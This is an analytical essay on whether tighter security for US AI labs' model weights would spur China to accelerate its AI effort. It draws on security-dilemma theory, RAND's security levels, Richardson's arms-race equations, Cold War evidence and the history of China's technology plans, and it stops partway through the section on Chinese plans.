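# China's own drive for AI, and whether securing US AI labs would fuel an arms race

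## The argument and the background it needs

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built many of the strongest models. The core of a trained model is its weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in a very large file. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Some analysts want the companies to guard these files as closely as a state guards military secrets. Others fear that China would take such protection as a sign that a race had begun, and would speed up its own work.

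One answer to that fear is that China's AI and chip programmes began years before American labs took security seriously, and would continue whatever the labs did. If so, tighter security would add little to the rivalry, and leaving the labs exposed to reassure China would achieve little. This answer conflates two quantities that can vary separately. China's independent drive is the part of its effort that would exist whatever the United States did. Its reaction strength is how much that effort changes when the United States takes a given step.

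### The security dilemma and two ways a rivalry can go wrong

The fear of provoking China rests on the security dilemma, an idea that John Herz, an American political scientist, named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each must worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats even if no group wants conquest.

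In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, contrasted two accounts of how rivals misjudge each other. In the spiral model, two states with fairly small differences mistake each other's defensive steps for hostility. One side applies pressure and expects the other to behave better. The other gets frightened or angry and becomes more aggressive, so the first decides it was too mild and presses harder. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious for its own reasons. It takes concessions as a sign of fear and asks for more, and may ignore later warnings until it goes too far and triggers a war.

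The two models imply opposite policies. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of MIT course notes from 2017, says that rewards are safer than punishments if the spiral model holds, and that the reverse is true if the deterrence model holds. Often one policy works while the other makes matters worse, so a government that picks the wrong model can cause the outcome it hoped to avoid.

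It is hard to tell which model fits. Jervis (1988) argued in *War and Misperception* that the two camps disagree mostly about the rival's intentions, which are very hard to establish even afterwards, with the archives open. He also warned that a visible spiral does not prove the spiral model. The United States and Japan traded ever harsher measures through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis thought these exchanges largely revealed an existing conflict, since Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China. A jump in Chinese AI spending after an American measure could be read the same way.

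Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that Jervis's two models overlook states that are both greedy and insecure. A greedy state wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and one that is also insecure responds to threats. If China is such a state, proof of its ambition does not show how it would respond to a locked-down American lab.

### What hardening a lab involves, and when it began

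Hardening means protecting a lab's models and methods from theft, through cyber defence, staff vetting and secrecy. The usual reference is a report on securing model weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND focused on the weights because a thief who has them can avoid nearly all the cost of making a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

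RAND sorted defences into five security levels, by the attacker that each could probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 consists of good ordinary practice applied everywhere, with all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Few people have access to the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. Data centres stay locked or under guard.
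- SL4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking groups. It adds isolated storage, hardware that caps how fast data can leave, integrity tests for some employees and vetting of investors.
- SL5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The weights sit on a completely isolated network except when in production use, everyone who enters does so under supervision, and protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret material.

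Only the upper end of this scale resembles a military site. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The labs' serious efforts to harden their security have no single start date. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the White House to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Both tied safety requirements, including security, to a model's capabilities. Practice seems to have lagged behind these commitments. The Washington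 Times (June 2024) carried an account from the consultancy Gladstone AI of a lab security official who saw no problem with Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own had appeared. The story is second-hand and concerns one official, but it suggests how low the baseline was. The same month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs* that without secure weights American companies were "just building AGI for the CCP". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.

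Estimates of progress since then are rough, because the labs do not publish their security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies, which build the most capable models, at broadly SL3. In the talk *Security*, a speaker at the research organisation FAR.AI guessed slightly lower, saying that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. The top level, SL5, is still only planned. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of 43 controls, aims to protect against nation-states by 2028 or 2029.

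So a fair starting date for the security work is 2023 or 2024, and it has mostly reached SL3, the level that stops criminals and insiders. American labs have barely begun the hardening that would keep out a determined Chinese intelligence service. China has therefore had little of it to react to, which limits what anyone can learn from its behaviour so far. Even if China has stayed calm about SL3, it might not stay calm about SL5, which would involve government help and Top Secret rules.

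### Hardening, access limits and export controls

People often use "security" to cover two other kinds of American measure, access limits and export controls. Access limits are rules on who may use a model. A company might refuse customers in China, or offer a powerful model only to chosen users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or technology abroad, such as the restrictions the US placed on selling advanced chips to China in October 2022.

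Hardening removes a chance to steal, access limits remove a service that Chinese firms could otherwise buy, and export controls remove goods that they were already buying and had built their plans around. Losing open trade would probably cause more resentment than losing a chance to steal, and a government can protest about it in public, which it can hardly do about a failed theft.

These categories overlap somewhat. RAND left misuse of a model's public interface outside its scope, but its SL3 measures include a cap on how many queries one set of credentials can make, because an attacker can use a model's answers to imitate it. Distillation does this by training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it almost certain that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on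 Western outputs in this way. They also cite reports that customers in China kept reaching OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had nominally closed the region. A query cap aimed at distillation is both hardening and an access limit. At the top of RAND's scale, vetting investors and restricting hardware suppliers could exclude Chinese money and parts, which would look much like a trade measure to Beijing.

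Still, the distinction matters, because most of the evidence about Chinese reactions concerns export controls and access limits. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025), a Chinese scholar writing for Tsinghua University, applies Herz's security dilemma directly to the AI rivalry. The American steps that Xiao lists are investment screening, export controls, limits on technology transfer and the Entity List (a US register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions). None of them involves lab security. Evidence from export controls therefore applies unevenly to lab security. A strong Chinese reaction to losing chips would not show that China would react strongly to more secure labs, but a weak reaction would be decent evidence that it would tolerate them, unless secrecy alarms it in a way that a trade ban does not.

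### The argument in four steps

Laid out in order, the case for hardening without much fear of escalation runs like this:

1. China set its AI and chip goals before American labs had serious security. This is a claim of fact, and dates can settle it.
2. Those goals do not depend on how well American labs guard their models. This is also a claim of fact, but about motives, so the evidence for it is indirect.
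3. So hardening adds little to China's effort. This is an inference.
4. So restraint, here meaning a US choice to leave its labs less secure in order to reassure China, buys little. This is a further inference.

China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, six years before the American labs' commitments of 2023. But this chronology doesn't show how China would react if the labs became more secure. A state can hold a goal for its own reasons and still pursue it faster or slower depending on what its rival does. Suppose that China would spend 100 units a year on AI if American labs stayed as they are. It could still spend 102 after the labs tightened their security, or 160. The third step of the argument requires a small reaction, which does not follow from China having a large independent drive.

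Jervis gives an example of the same mistake. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, reasoned that if Americans were in doubt about Soviet intentions, they should build up their arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, the weapons would be needed, and if not, the buildup would only waste money. His reasoning left out the possibility that a peaceful Soviet Union might feel threatened and arm in return.

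Better security at US AI labs could alarm China because the AI it protects may be threatening, even though security by itself threatens nobody. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy, even one that a state adopts alone, shares most features of a cooperative one. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts think espionage would make any national lead in AI short-lived. If Chinese leaders count on that, they may conclude from effective hardening that an American lead could last. Secrecy also hides intentions. Jervis observed that the Soviet Union had well-placed spies with good access to American thinking during and after the Second World War, and suggested that both sides may gain if such access shows that a rival's motives are defensive. Labs that keep spies out also remove this source of reassurance.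 Hardening could therefore contribute to escalation in both ways, though neither argument shows that the effect would be large.

The final inference, about restraint, is weaker when applied to a bargain in which China gives something up in return than to restraint that the United States offers alone. But leaving a lab unguarded gives away more than most concessions do. The MIT notes list cumulative resources, where each gain makes the next one easier, as a reason for firmness. Stolen model weights fit that description well, since a strong model helps to build its successor. Leaving them exposed could speed up China's programme more than alarm over tighter US security would.

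Dodge and Hochberg come closest to accepting the argument's later steps, though their subject is treaties and export controls. They argue that Beijing's political aims conflict with American ones, and that it would join an AI agreement only to gain an advantage and would cheat. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, tools and cloud access rather than negotiate.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a spiral in which American talk of a winner-take-all contest, together with chip controls, pushes China to accelerate. Werner counts a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024 among China's acts of retaliation, but notes that it was the third round of state-led investment in a decade, which fits independent drive at least as well. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) also warns that the race story could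 become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing towards AI far beyond human ability, but may feel compelled to if that story takes hold. They add that secrecy and technology controls have not reached the level of the nuclear arms race. SL5 would bring the labs considerably closer to that level.

None of these writers argues for or against the idea that guarding labs would cause escalation. Werner, who worries most about provoking China, even calls securing model weights the most critical factor in keeping the American lead.

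## How much of a rival's effort is reaction: theory and Cold War data

Better security at American labs might raise China's AI effort from 100 units to 102 or to 160, depending on how strongly China reacts. Researchers have tried to measure this reaction strength in arms races for about a century. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began this work while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, but his model reached a wide readership only in 1960, after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the model's place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

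### Richardson's equations

The model follows the arms of two rivals over time. If x stands for China's AI effort and y for the American one, the equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the speed at which China's effort grows or shrinks. The right side adds up what drives it:

- ky is China's reaction to American effort, and the constant k is its reaction strength. Before the First World War Britain followed a rule of this kind, which was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.
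- −ax is what Richardson called fatigue. The more China already spends, the more the burden slows further growth.
- g is a constant push that does not depend on what either side currently spends. Richardson called it grievance. Here it stands for China's independent drive.

The second equation does the same for the United States, with l as its reaction strength, b as its fatigue and h as its independent drive.

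Treating g as independent drive is only approximate, because a grievance can come from something the other state did years ago. Part of g may therefore be a reaction to past American actions. The other constants are open to interpretation too. Smith points out that a could measure fatigue, the speed at which a state moves towards a level it wants, or bureaucratic inertia, and that the equation would look the same in each case. He considers this vagueness both a strength and a weakness, because researchers can apply the model almost anywhere but rarely know what would refute it.

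AI fits the model only loosely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds broad agreement that the AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy. So x has to include commercial work, and a good part of g is then ordinary business ambition.

Both efforts stop changing when dx/dt and dy/dt are zero. The second equation then gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting that into the first gives:

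ax = k(lx + h)/b + g

Multiplying by b and collecting the terms in x gives China's effort at equilibrium:

x* = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl)

The two sides settle at this point only if ab is larger than kl, meaning the brakes on both sides outweigh their reactions to each other. Otherwise each increase provokes a larger one, and in the model both efforts grow without limit. Richardson thought such growth could lead to war, and Smith adds that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

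### What lab security adds to the model

Suppose that the United States hardens its labs by an amount s, and that each unit of hardening pushes China's effort up with strength m. China's equation becomes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g + ms

The equilibrium changes to x* = (kh + bg + bms)/(ab − kl). One more unit of hardening therefore raises China's effort by:

bm/(ab − kl)

This expression does not contain g. In the model, China's independent drive has no influence on how much hardening adds.

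This example compares a China with a strong independent drive to one with a weak drive, using a = b = 1, k = l = 0.2, h = 8 and m = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for China.

| | Strong drive (g = 8) | Weak drive (g = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| China's effort before hardening | 10.00 | 3.75 |
| Part of it that is reaction to American effort | 2.00 (20%) | 1.75 (47%) |
| China's effort after one unit of hardening | 10.52 | 4.27 |
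| Increase from hardening | 0.52 (5%) | 0.52 (14%) |

The strongly driven China looks much less reactive because only a fifth of its effort is a response to the United States, but hardening adds the same 0.52 units in both columns. A large independent drive makes the reaction a smaller share of the total without changing its size. Evidence that China would pursue AI anyway can therefore support the claim that hardening would change its effort by a small percentage, but not the claim that hardening would add little in absolute terms. The absolute figure is the relevant one if the concern is how much additional AI capability China builds.

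China's direct response to hardening accounts for 0.5 of the 0.52. The remaining 0.02 comes from feedback. The United States raises its own effort by about 0.10 in response to China's increase, and China reacts to that. The feedback grows quickly as the two countries react more strongly to each other. If k and l were 0.8 instead of 0.2, the same unit of hardening would raise China's effort by 1.39. So the effect of securing the labs depends partly on how tense the rivalry already is.

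### When a strong drive does limit the reaction

The formula assumes that China can always do more. If it cannot, the original argument regains much of its force. Suppose that money, skilled people or advanced chips cap China's effort at 10 units. Hardening then adds nothing when g = 8, because China is already at the cap, but still adds 0.52 when g = 2. In this case a strong independent drive does reduce the reaction, because it has already used up the resources China would need to react.

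Adding a resource limit is a familiar amendment to Richardson's model. Smith reports that economists who used the model usually added national income to represent the budget limit, and that others assumed a fixed stock of resources. Applying the amendment to AI requires evidence that a shortage of some input holds China back, and that China could not get more of that input by trying harder. A chip shortage could limit this year's training runs but still leave China free to spend more on building chip factories. Even if China's total effort is capped, it could shift some of that effort, for instance from consumer products to military systems.

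In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Henry Kissinger told the Senate that it would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cites evidence that it did the opposite. William Odom, a former director of the National Security Agency, judged from a Soviet defence official's comments that the treaty had allowed the Soviets considerably more offensive weapons than they would otherwise have had. The political scientist David Yost attributed this to the treaty sparing them a choice between defence and offence. If that is right, a ceiling limited Soviet spending, but the Soviets still responded to American actions by shifting resources within it.

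AI may also depart from Richardson's model in the other direction, by offering increasing returns. His equations assume that each additional unit of effort yields no more than the one before. Smith cites work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator on technologies with increasing returns, where success makes further success easier. A rivalry over such a technology can settle at either a low or a high level of effort. A modest push might then do almost nothing, or might move both sides from the low level to the high one. This possibility is hard to dismiss because strong models help to build their successors, and a constant figure like 0.52 could overstate or understate a rival's reaction.

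Effort and capability can also change in different directions. Smith warns that military spending measures a state's inputs, and that states differ in what they get from them. If China has been relying on stolen American methods, securing US labs effectively might force it to spend more on its own research and still leave it with weaker models. An observer who tracked only Chinese budgets would count that as escalation, even though the American lead had grown.

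### Whether hardening looks like a threat

The argument also works if m is close to zero, meaning that China does not find hardening threatening. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. A border fortress, for example, protects its owner but cannot be used to invade anyone, so states that can rely on such defences can make themselves safer without making their neighbours less safe.

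Locks, vetting and isolated networks look much like the fortress, but the Cold War shows that a purely protective system can still alarm a rival. The National Security Archive (2021), a research library of declassified documents, describes a lunch at the US-Soviet summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. There the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to a bemused Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. Each side relied on its ability to strike back after an attack. Defences that stopped the retaliatory missiles would take that ability away from the other side, which would then build more missiles to get through.

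Lab security would work like a missile shield if China's leaders were counting on theft to stay within reach of the United States, and like a fortress if they expected to do so through their own research. A strong independent drive is some evidence for the second case, so the drive may matter through its effect on m. But a state can have a large programme of its own and still depend on espionage for the last step.

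AI is also hard to sort into military and civilian uses. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis by Kot (2025), extends Jervis's idea from weapons to such technologies. Kot argues that states judge a rival's intentions by the technology and also by how far private firms answer to the rival's government and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. The closer these ties, the more likely outsiders are to assume a military purpose.

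Kot tests this on American policy since the 1990s. Washington long approved exports to Chinese civilian users and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the military. As Chinese firms, the state and the army grew closer, American officials found it harder to tell civilian users from military ones, and they moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot acknowledges that this is a single case, and it concerns how Washington read Beijing. If Beijing reads Washington in the same way, its reaction would depend a good deal on how US labs are secured. Buying better locks would not bring a company closer to the state, but giving its staff government clearances and having intelligence agencies help run its networks would, and Chinese observers could then reasonably treat its work as military. The highest security level that RAND described would probably need such government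 help.

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who formalized the spiral model using game theory, argued that a rival learns about a state's motives from a step only if peaceful and aggressive states would differ in how likely they are to take it. Charles Glaser's work on military strategy uses similar reasoning. By this logic, a concession reassures a rival only if an expansionist state would be reluctant to make it.

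Suppose Chinese planners think the United States is equally likely to want dominance or only safety. If it would protect its labs from thieves with a probability of 90% in either case, seeing protected labs leaves the planners' estimate at 50%. But if a United States seeking dominance would put the labs under Top Secret rules with a probability of 90%, and one seeking only safety would do so with a probability of 60%, seeing those rules imposed would raise the planners' estimate that it wants dominance from 50% to 60%. These figures are also invented, but ordinary hardening seems much closer to the first case, because almost anyone with something valuable guards it. By the same logic, leaving labs open would reassure China only if a United States seeking dominance would never do so, but American companies left them fairly open for years because security was costly and inconvenient.

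Even a positive m would not settle what the United States should do. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether a buildup is the best available way for a state to protect itself. If it is, the state should go ahead even though its rival may respond. By the same reasoning, the United States should weigh the harm from China's likely reaction against the value of what hardening the labs would keep from being stolen.

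### The dispute over Soviet behaviour

Americans argued for decades over how far Soviet weapons programmes were a reaction to their own. Those who saw mostly reaction took the slogan "action-reaction phenomenon" from a speech McNamara gave in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) reproduces the passage, in which he said that a nuclear buildup on either side, or even a realistic prospect of one, necessarily triggers reactions on the other, whatever either side intends. In the same speech he endorsed a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China.

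McNamara had not always worried about this. In December 1962 he told President Kennedy that he would take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, double it and buy that, because the country could not risk having too few. He kept some of this caution in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (McNamara 1967), where he said that security depended on preparing for the worst plausible case. He doubted that the Soviets were seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, since the United States would keep its power to retaliate whatever they intended. A planner who thinks this way responds to what a rival could do and gives little weight to reassurance about its motives. If Chinese planners do the same, American AI capability will influence them far more than how friendly or secretive the labs are.

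Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, dismissed the thesis as a "portentous tautology" in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974. The charge has some merit, because if any Soviet weapon that follows any American one counts as a reaction, however late or different, no evidence could refute McNamara. Wohlstetter also compared the Pentagon's forecasts with later Soviet deployments, and argued that the United States had mostly underestimated Soviet missile forces since the early 1960s. This weakened the case that exaggerated fears drove American building. But he accepted that the superpowers competed, as Arms Control Wonk notes, and thought the United States was not competing hard enough.

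The most quoted line in the dispute came from Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who supported arms control. Trachtenberg and colleagues trace it to his 1979 testimony to the House Budget Committee, where he said Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Other versions say "slow down" or "stop" instead of "cut". Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, quoted the "stop" version to the Senate in January 1981 as he asked for a larger budget, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

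The second half of Brown's line shows only that the Soviets had an independent drive, though the line is usually taken to mean that they did not react. In the worked example, a China with g = 8 makes a large effort even when American effort is low, but a larger one when American effort is high. Brown did not say whether the Soviets built as much after American cuts as after American increases, and that comparison is needed to estimate the reaction strength. The comparison is also complicated by the years it takes to design and produce major weapons, since Soviet deliveries in the late 1970s partly reflected decisions made before the American cuts.

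The premise that Soviet military spending was growing steadily also came into doubt. A Boston Globe article of February 1983, kept by the Reagan Library (1983), described a growing dispute inside the US intelligence agencies over new CIA analyses of the Soviet arms budget. The CIA concluded that year that the growth of Soviet military spending had slowed since 1976. If so, it was already slowing when Brown testified. The CIA's conclusion does not establish the cause, and Soviet economic trouble is at least as plausible an explanation as American policy.

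Trachtenberg and colleagues make the fullest case against the action-reaction thesis. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours nuclear modernisation, they drew on declassified documents and on interviews with people including more than a dozen former senior American officials. They found almost no evidence that other countries matched American restraint. But they do not deny that the two sides influenced each other, and several of their examples are reactions. Richard Perle told them that McNamara's decision to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missile silos gave the Soviets a fixed set of targets to design their forces against, which helped fuel their buildup. They also argue that sending American missiles to Europe in the 1980s halted a Soviet buildup there and made possible a treaty that removed such missiles on both sides.

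These examples are hard to reconcile with the view of another of their witnesses, Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official. He told them that the belief in reciprocal restraint wrongly assumes that the Russians react to the United States at all. Miller's view implies that k is zero, while Perle's implies that it is negative, so that a smaller American effort draws out a larger Soviet one, as the deterrence model predicts. On either view, unilateral restraint is unlikely to succeed. But if Perle is right, American choices did affect what Moscow built, and a strong independent drive can therefore coexist with a strong reaction.

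Two official studies that Trachtenberg and colleagues quote give a more mixed account. Ernest May and three co-authors, in a history written for the Pentagon in 1981, found complex patterns of mutual influence. They rejected sweeping claims about action-reaction cycles and, just as firmly, claims that fixed Soviet plans or the momentum of technology explained everything. John Hines and two colleagues, in a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, found that Soviet weapons technology responded to American advances, but that the number of weapons built depended mainly on a vast defence industry's need for stable production.

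The finding by Hines and colleagues is only partly reassuring about AI. It supports the view that a rival's industrial effort can be driven largely from within. But the study also found that the Soviets responded to American technical advances, and American AI labs produce such advances. If China resembles the Soviet Union in this respect, its total spending might hardly change while the direction of its research closely followed American work.

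### What the spending statistics found

Scholars also tried to estimate directly how strongly rivals react to each other. Richardson took the exponential growth in the two European alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model. Smith explains that this was weak evidence, because spending could grow in the same way if each side's domestic arms industry pushed it up, or if both sides were responding to a third country. Statisticians call this difficulty in telling causes apart an identification problem.

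Later studies typically used yearly spending figures to test whether one superpower's past spending helped predict the other's, after allowing for what the other had spent the year before. Most found little evidence that it did. Aboughoushe wrote in a 1992 dissertation, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, that most of this research suggested domestic forces overwhelmingly drove both superpowers' weapons purchases. Almost three decades later, Smith reported that most surveys find limited evidence of a stable Richardson-type reaction in any rivalry. India and Pakistan were a partial exception. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted the model better, but the pattern seemed to break down around the time both countries went nuclear.

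These findings support the view that rivals mostly act for their own reasons, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because several features of the data would hide a reaction if there were one.

Last year's budget is a very strong predictor of this year's, which leaves little for the rival's spending to explain. The Soviet figures were also poor. Walsh, writing on the debate of the 1970s, notes that roubles were hard to value in dollars, military work was spread across many ministries, and the Soviet state was secretive. Random errors in the figures for a rival's spending tend to pull its estimated influence towards zero, so bad data can make a country seem not to react to its rival when it does. Shishko (1977), in *Defense budget interactions revisited*, tested how far better data and methods would help. He took an existing model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets, put in the CIA's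 new estimates of Soviet spending, and estimated the equations both one at a time and jointly. Neither method produced figures that could help the United States choose a strategy.

Statistical work kept casting doubt on any American reaction to Soviet spending, yet American officials routinely cited that spending to justify larger budgets. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, Ostrom and Marra (1986) argued that a model could reconcile the two if it followed the American budget through its successive stages and used a new estimate of the Soviet side. Their result suggests that simple tests missed a reaction that took place inside the budget process, though officials may also cite a rival to sell a budget they want for other reasons.

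Anticipation could also hide a reaction. If each government forecasts the other's actions and adjusts in advance, the response may come before the action, and a search for delayed responses will miss it. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, examined American and Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility and the size of the American economy together, letting each influence all the others over time. Their results were consistent with each government forming sensible expectations of the other. After a shock, spending on both sides rose and fell in cycles, which were shorter in the United States, and the rivalry as a whole stayed stable. That would correspond to the stable case in Richardson's model, where the brakes outweigh the reactions.

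Aboughoushe blamed the use of totals. He argued that an arms race consists of smaller races between particular weapons and the weapons meant to counter them, and that totals hide these smaller races. He built a new model and tested it on counts of nuclear warheads. The two superpowers reacted to each other in submarine warheads from 1972 to 1987, and they interacted strongly but unequally in warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles from 1960 to 1971. Total warheads showed no sign of interaction from 1967 to 1984. Each test rests on fewer than 20 yearly figures, and testing several weapons and periods raises the chance of finding a pattern by luck. Still, the result agrees with the finding by Hines and colleagues that the Soviets responded selectively. Total Chinese spending on AI could likewise hide a sharp reaction in one part of the programme.

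A more basic objection is that independent drive and reaction cannot be separated. In *The Dimension of Superpower Rivalry*, Williams and McGinnis (1992) looked for a common factor underlying US and Soviet military spending and diplomatic hostility. One factor explained much of the variation, with some evidence of a second. They concluded that if the same rivalry drives both sides, dividing the causes into internal and external ones is misleading.

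This is a serious warning against using budgets to calculate what percentage of China's effort is its own. It is less of a problem for asking how China's effort would differ if American labs were more secure, a question that makes sense even if nobody can separate the reasons the two countries' spending moves together. Answering it requires evidence of reactions to particular steps, which the Cold War studies do not provide. They estimated responses to weapons and military budgets, which correspond to k, but none estimated m, the response to a rival protecting its secrets.

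### When secrecy itself prompts a rival

There is one well-known case of a rival reacting to secrecy. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through Western physics journals for responses to this work and found none. The leading Western specialists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that the subject had become secret because the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

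Flyorov was right about what the silence meant. The physicist Leo Szilard had pressed colleagues to withhold papers on fission before any bomb project was under way. Hatz describes research by Katja Grace, who concluded that these efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Flyorov's letter suggests that they also did some harm, because withholding papers helped reveal the work.

The letter probably mattered much less than its fame suggests. Soviet intelligence had obtained reports on the British bomb project in the autumn of 1941, months before Flyorov wrote, and it is unclear whether Stalin ever read his appeal. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, but the programme stayed small for the rest of the war. It became a crash effort only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. In Richardson's terms, secrecy drew a real but modest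 response, far smaller than the response to the weapon itself.

Secrecy can also raise a rival's effort by leaving it to guess at its opponent's strength. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) recounts how James Schlesinger, then an analyst at RAND, explained the buildup that gave the United States nuclear superiority until the mid-1960s. Pearl Harbor had left Americans afraid of surprise attack. They assumed that the Soviets shared their priorities and had raced ahead in long-range bombers and missiles, so they built quickly to close gaps that did not exist. Schlesinger's explanation stressed American history and habits of thought, which count as independent drive, but Soviet secrecy made the mistake easier because the United States could not readily check what the Soviets had.

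Chinese observers know far more about American AI than Flyorov or those American planners knew about their rivals. They can use many of the leading models or read results from others who have used them, and securing the weights does not change that. They would have to guess much more if a lab kept its best models for internal use and stopped describing them.

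## What Chinese plans said, and when

The case for securing American labs starts from the claim that China set its AI and chip goals before those labs had serious security. The Chinese government publishes most of its technology plans, so anyone can check the dates. The plans also give officials' reasons, which help answer the harder question of whether the goals depended on American behaviour. Ministries write plans partly to win money and approval, so the stated reasons may not be fully reliable, but a reason that recurs for decades probably reflects a real concern.

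### Chips and high technology, 1956 to 2015

China wanted chips long before it wanted AI. According to Tiffert's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, the government first put semiconductors into a state plan in 1956. Chinese engineers made their first integrated circuit in 1965, seven years after the Americans, but by the 1970s China had fallen far behind some of its neighbours. Tiffert links China's later persistence to the memory of repeated invasions in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when inferior technology left the country vulnerable. That fear is older than the rivalry over AI and did not begin with the United States, although the United States already had a trade embargo on China in 1956.

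The 863 Program, China's first broad state effort in high technology, is named for March 1986, when four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, urging him to invest in strategically important fields. He agreed. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* gives the reason as the "global challenges of new technology revolution and competition". Work began that November in seven fields, from biology to energy. By Chinese accounts, Deng's government set aside 10 billion yuan for the program. By 1990 the program's automation field included research on AI and intelligent robots.

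Historians usually read the scientists' letter to Deng as a response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative and to European and Japanese research programmes of the same years. The Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983, was a project to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021) recounts a July 1985 meeting where Chinese space officials and scientists discussed possible responses to it. The letter proposed that China track the strategic technologies of foreign countries. All four scientists who wrote it belonged to the military-industrial complex, according to *China’s S&T and Innovation Efforts* (2018), the analyst Dean Cheng's testimony to the US Congress.

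The 863 Program, an early ancestor of China's AI effort, was therefore partly a reaction to Reagan's missile-defence project, which suggests that even defensive measures can prompt a rival to act. But Reagan's project only helps to explain why China started the programme in 1986, not why it continued for decades. The programme spread far beyond missiles and outlasted the American project, which the United States ended in 1993. When the State Council renewed the programme in 2001, the science ministry's aims included industrial competitiveness, intellectual property and better farming, along with national security.

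The State Council's science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020 made "indigenous innovation" a national goal. It aimed to raise spending on research and development (R&D) to 2.5% of GDP by 2020 and to cut reliance on foreign technology to below 30%. According to the plan, China could not buy the core technologies that mattered most to its economy and security. One of the plan's 16 megaprojects covered core electronic devices, high-end general-purpose chips and basic software. In 2017 the State Council assigned AI hardware and software to the same megaproject, according to a translators' note in the *Full Translation* (2017) of the AIDP by DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

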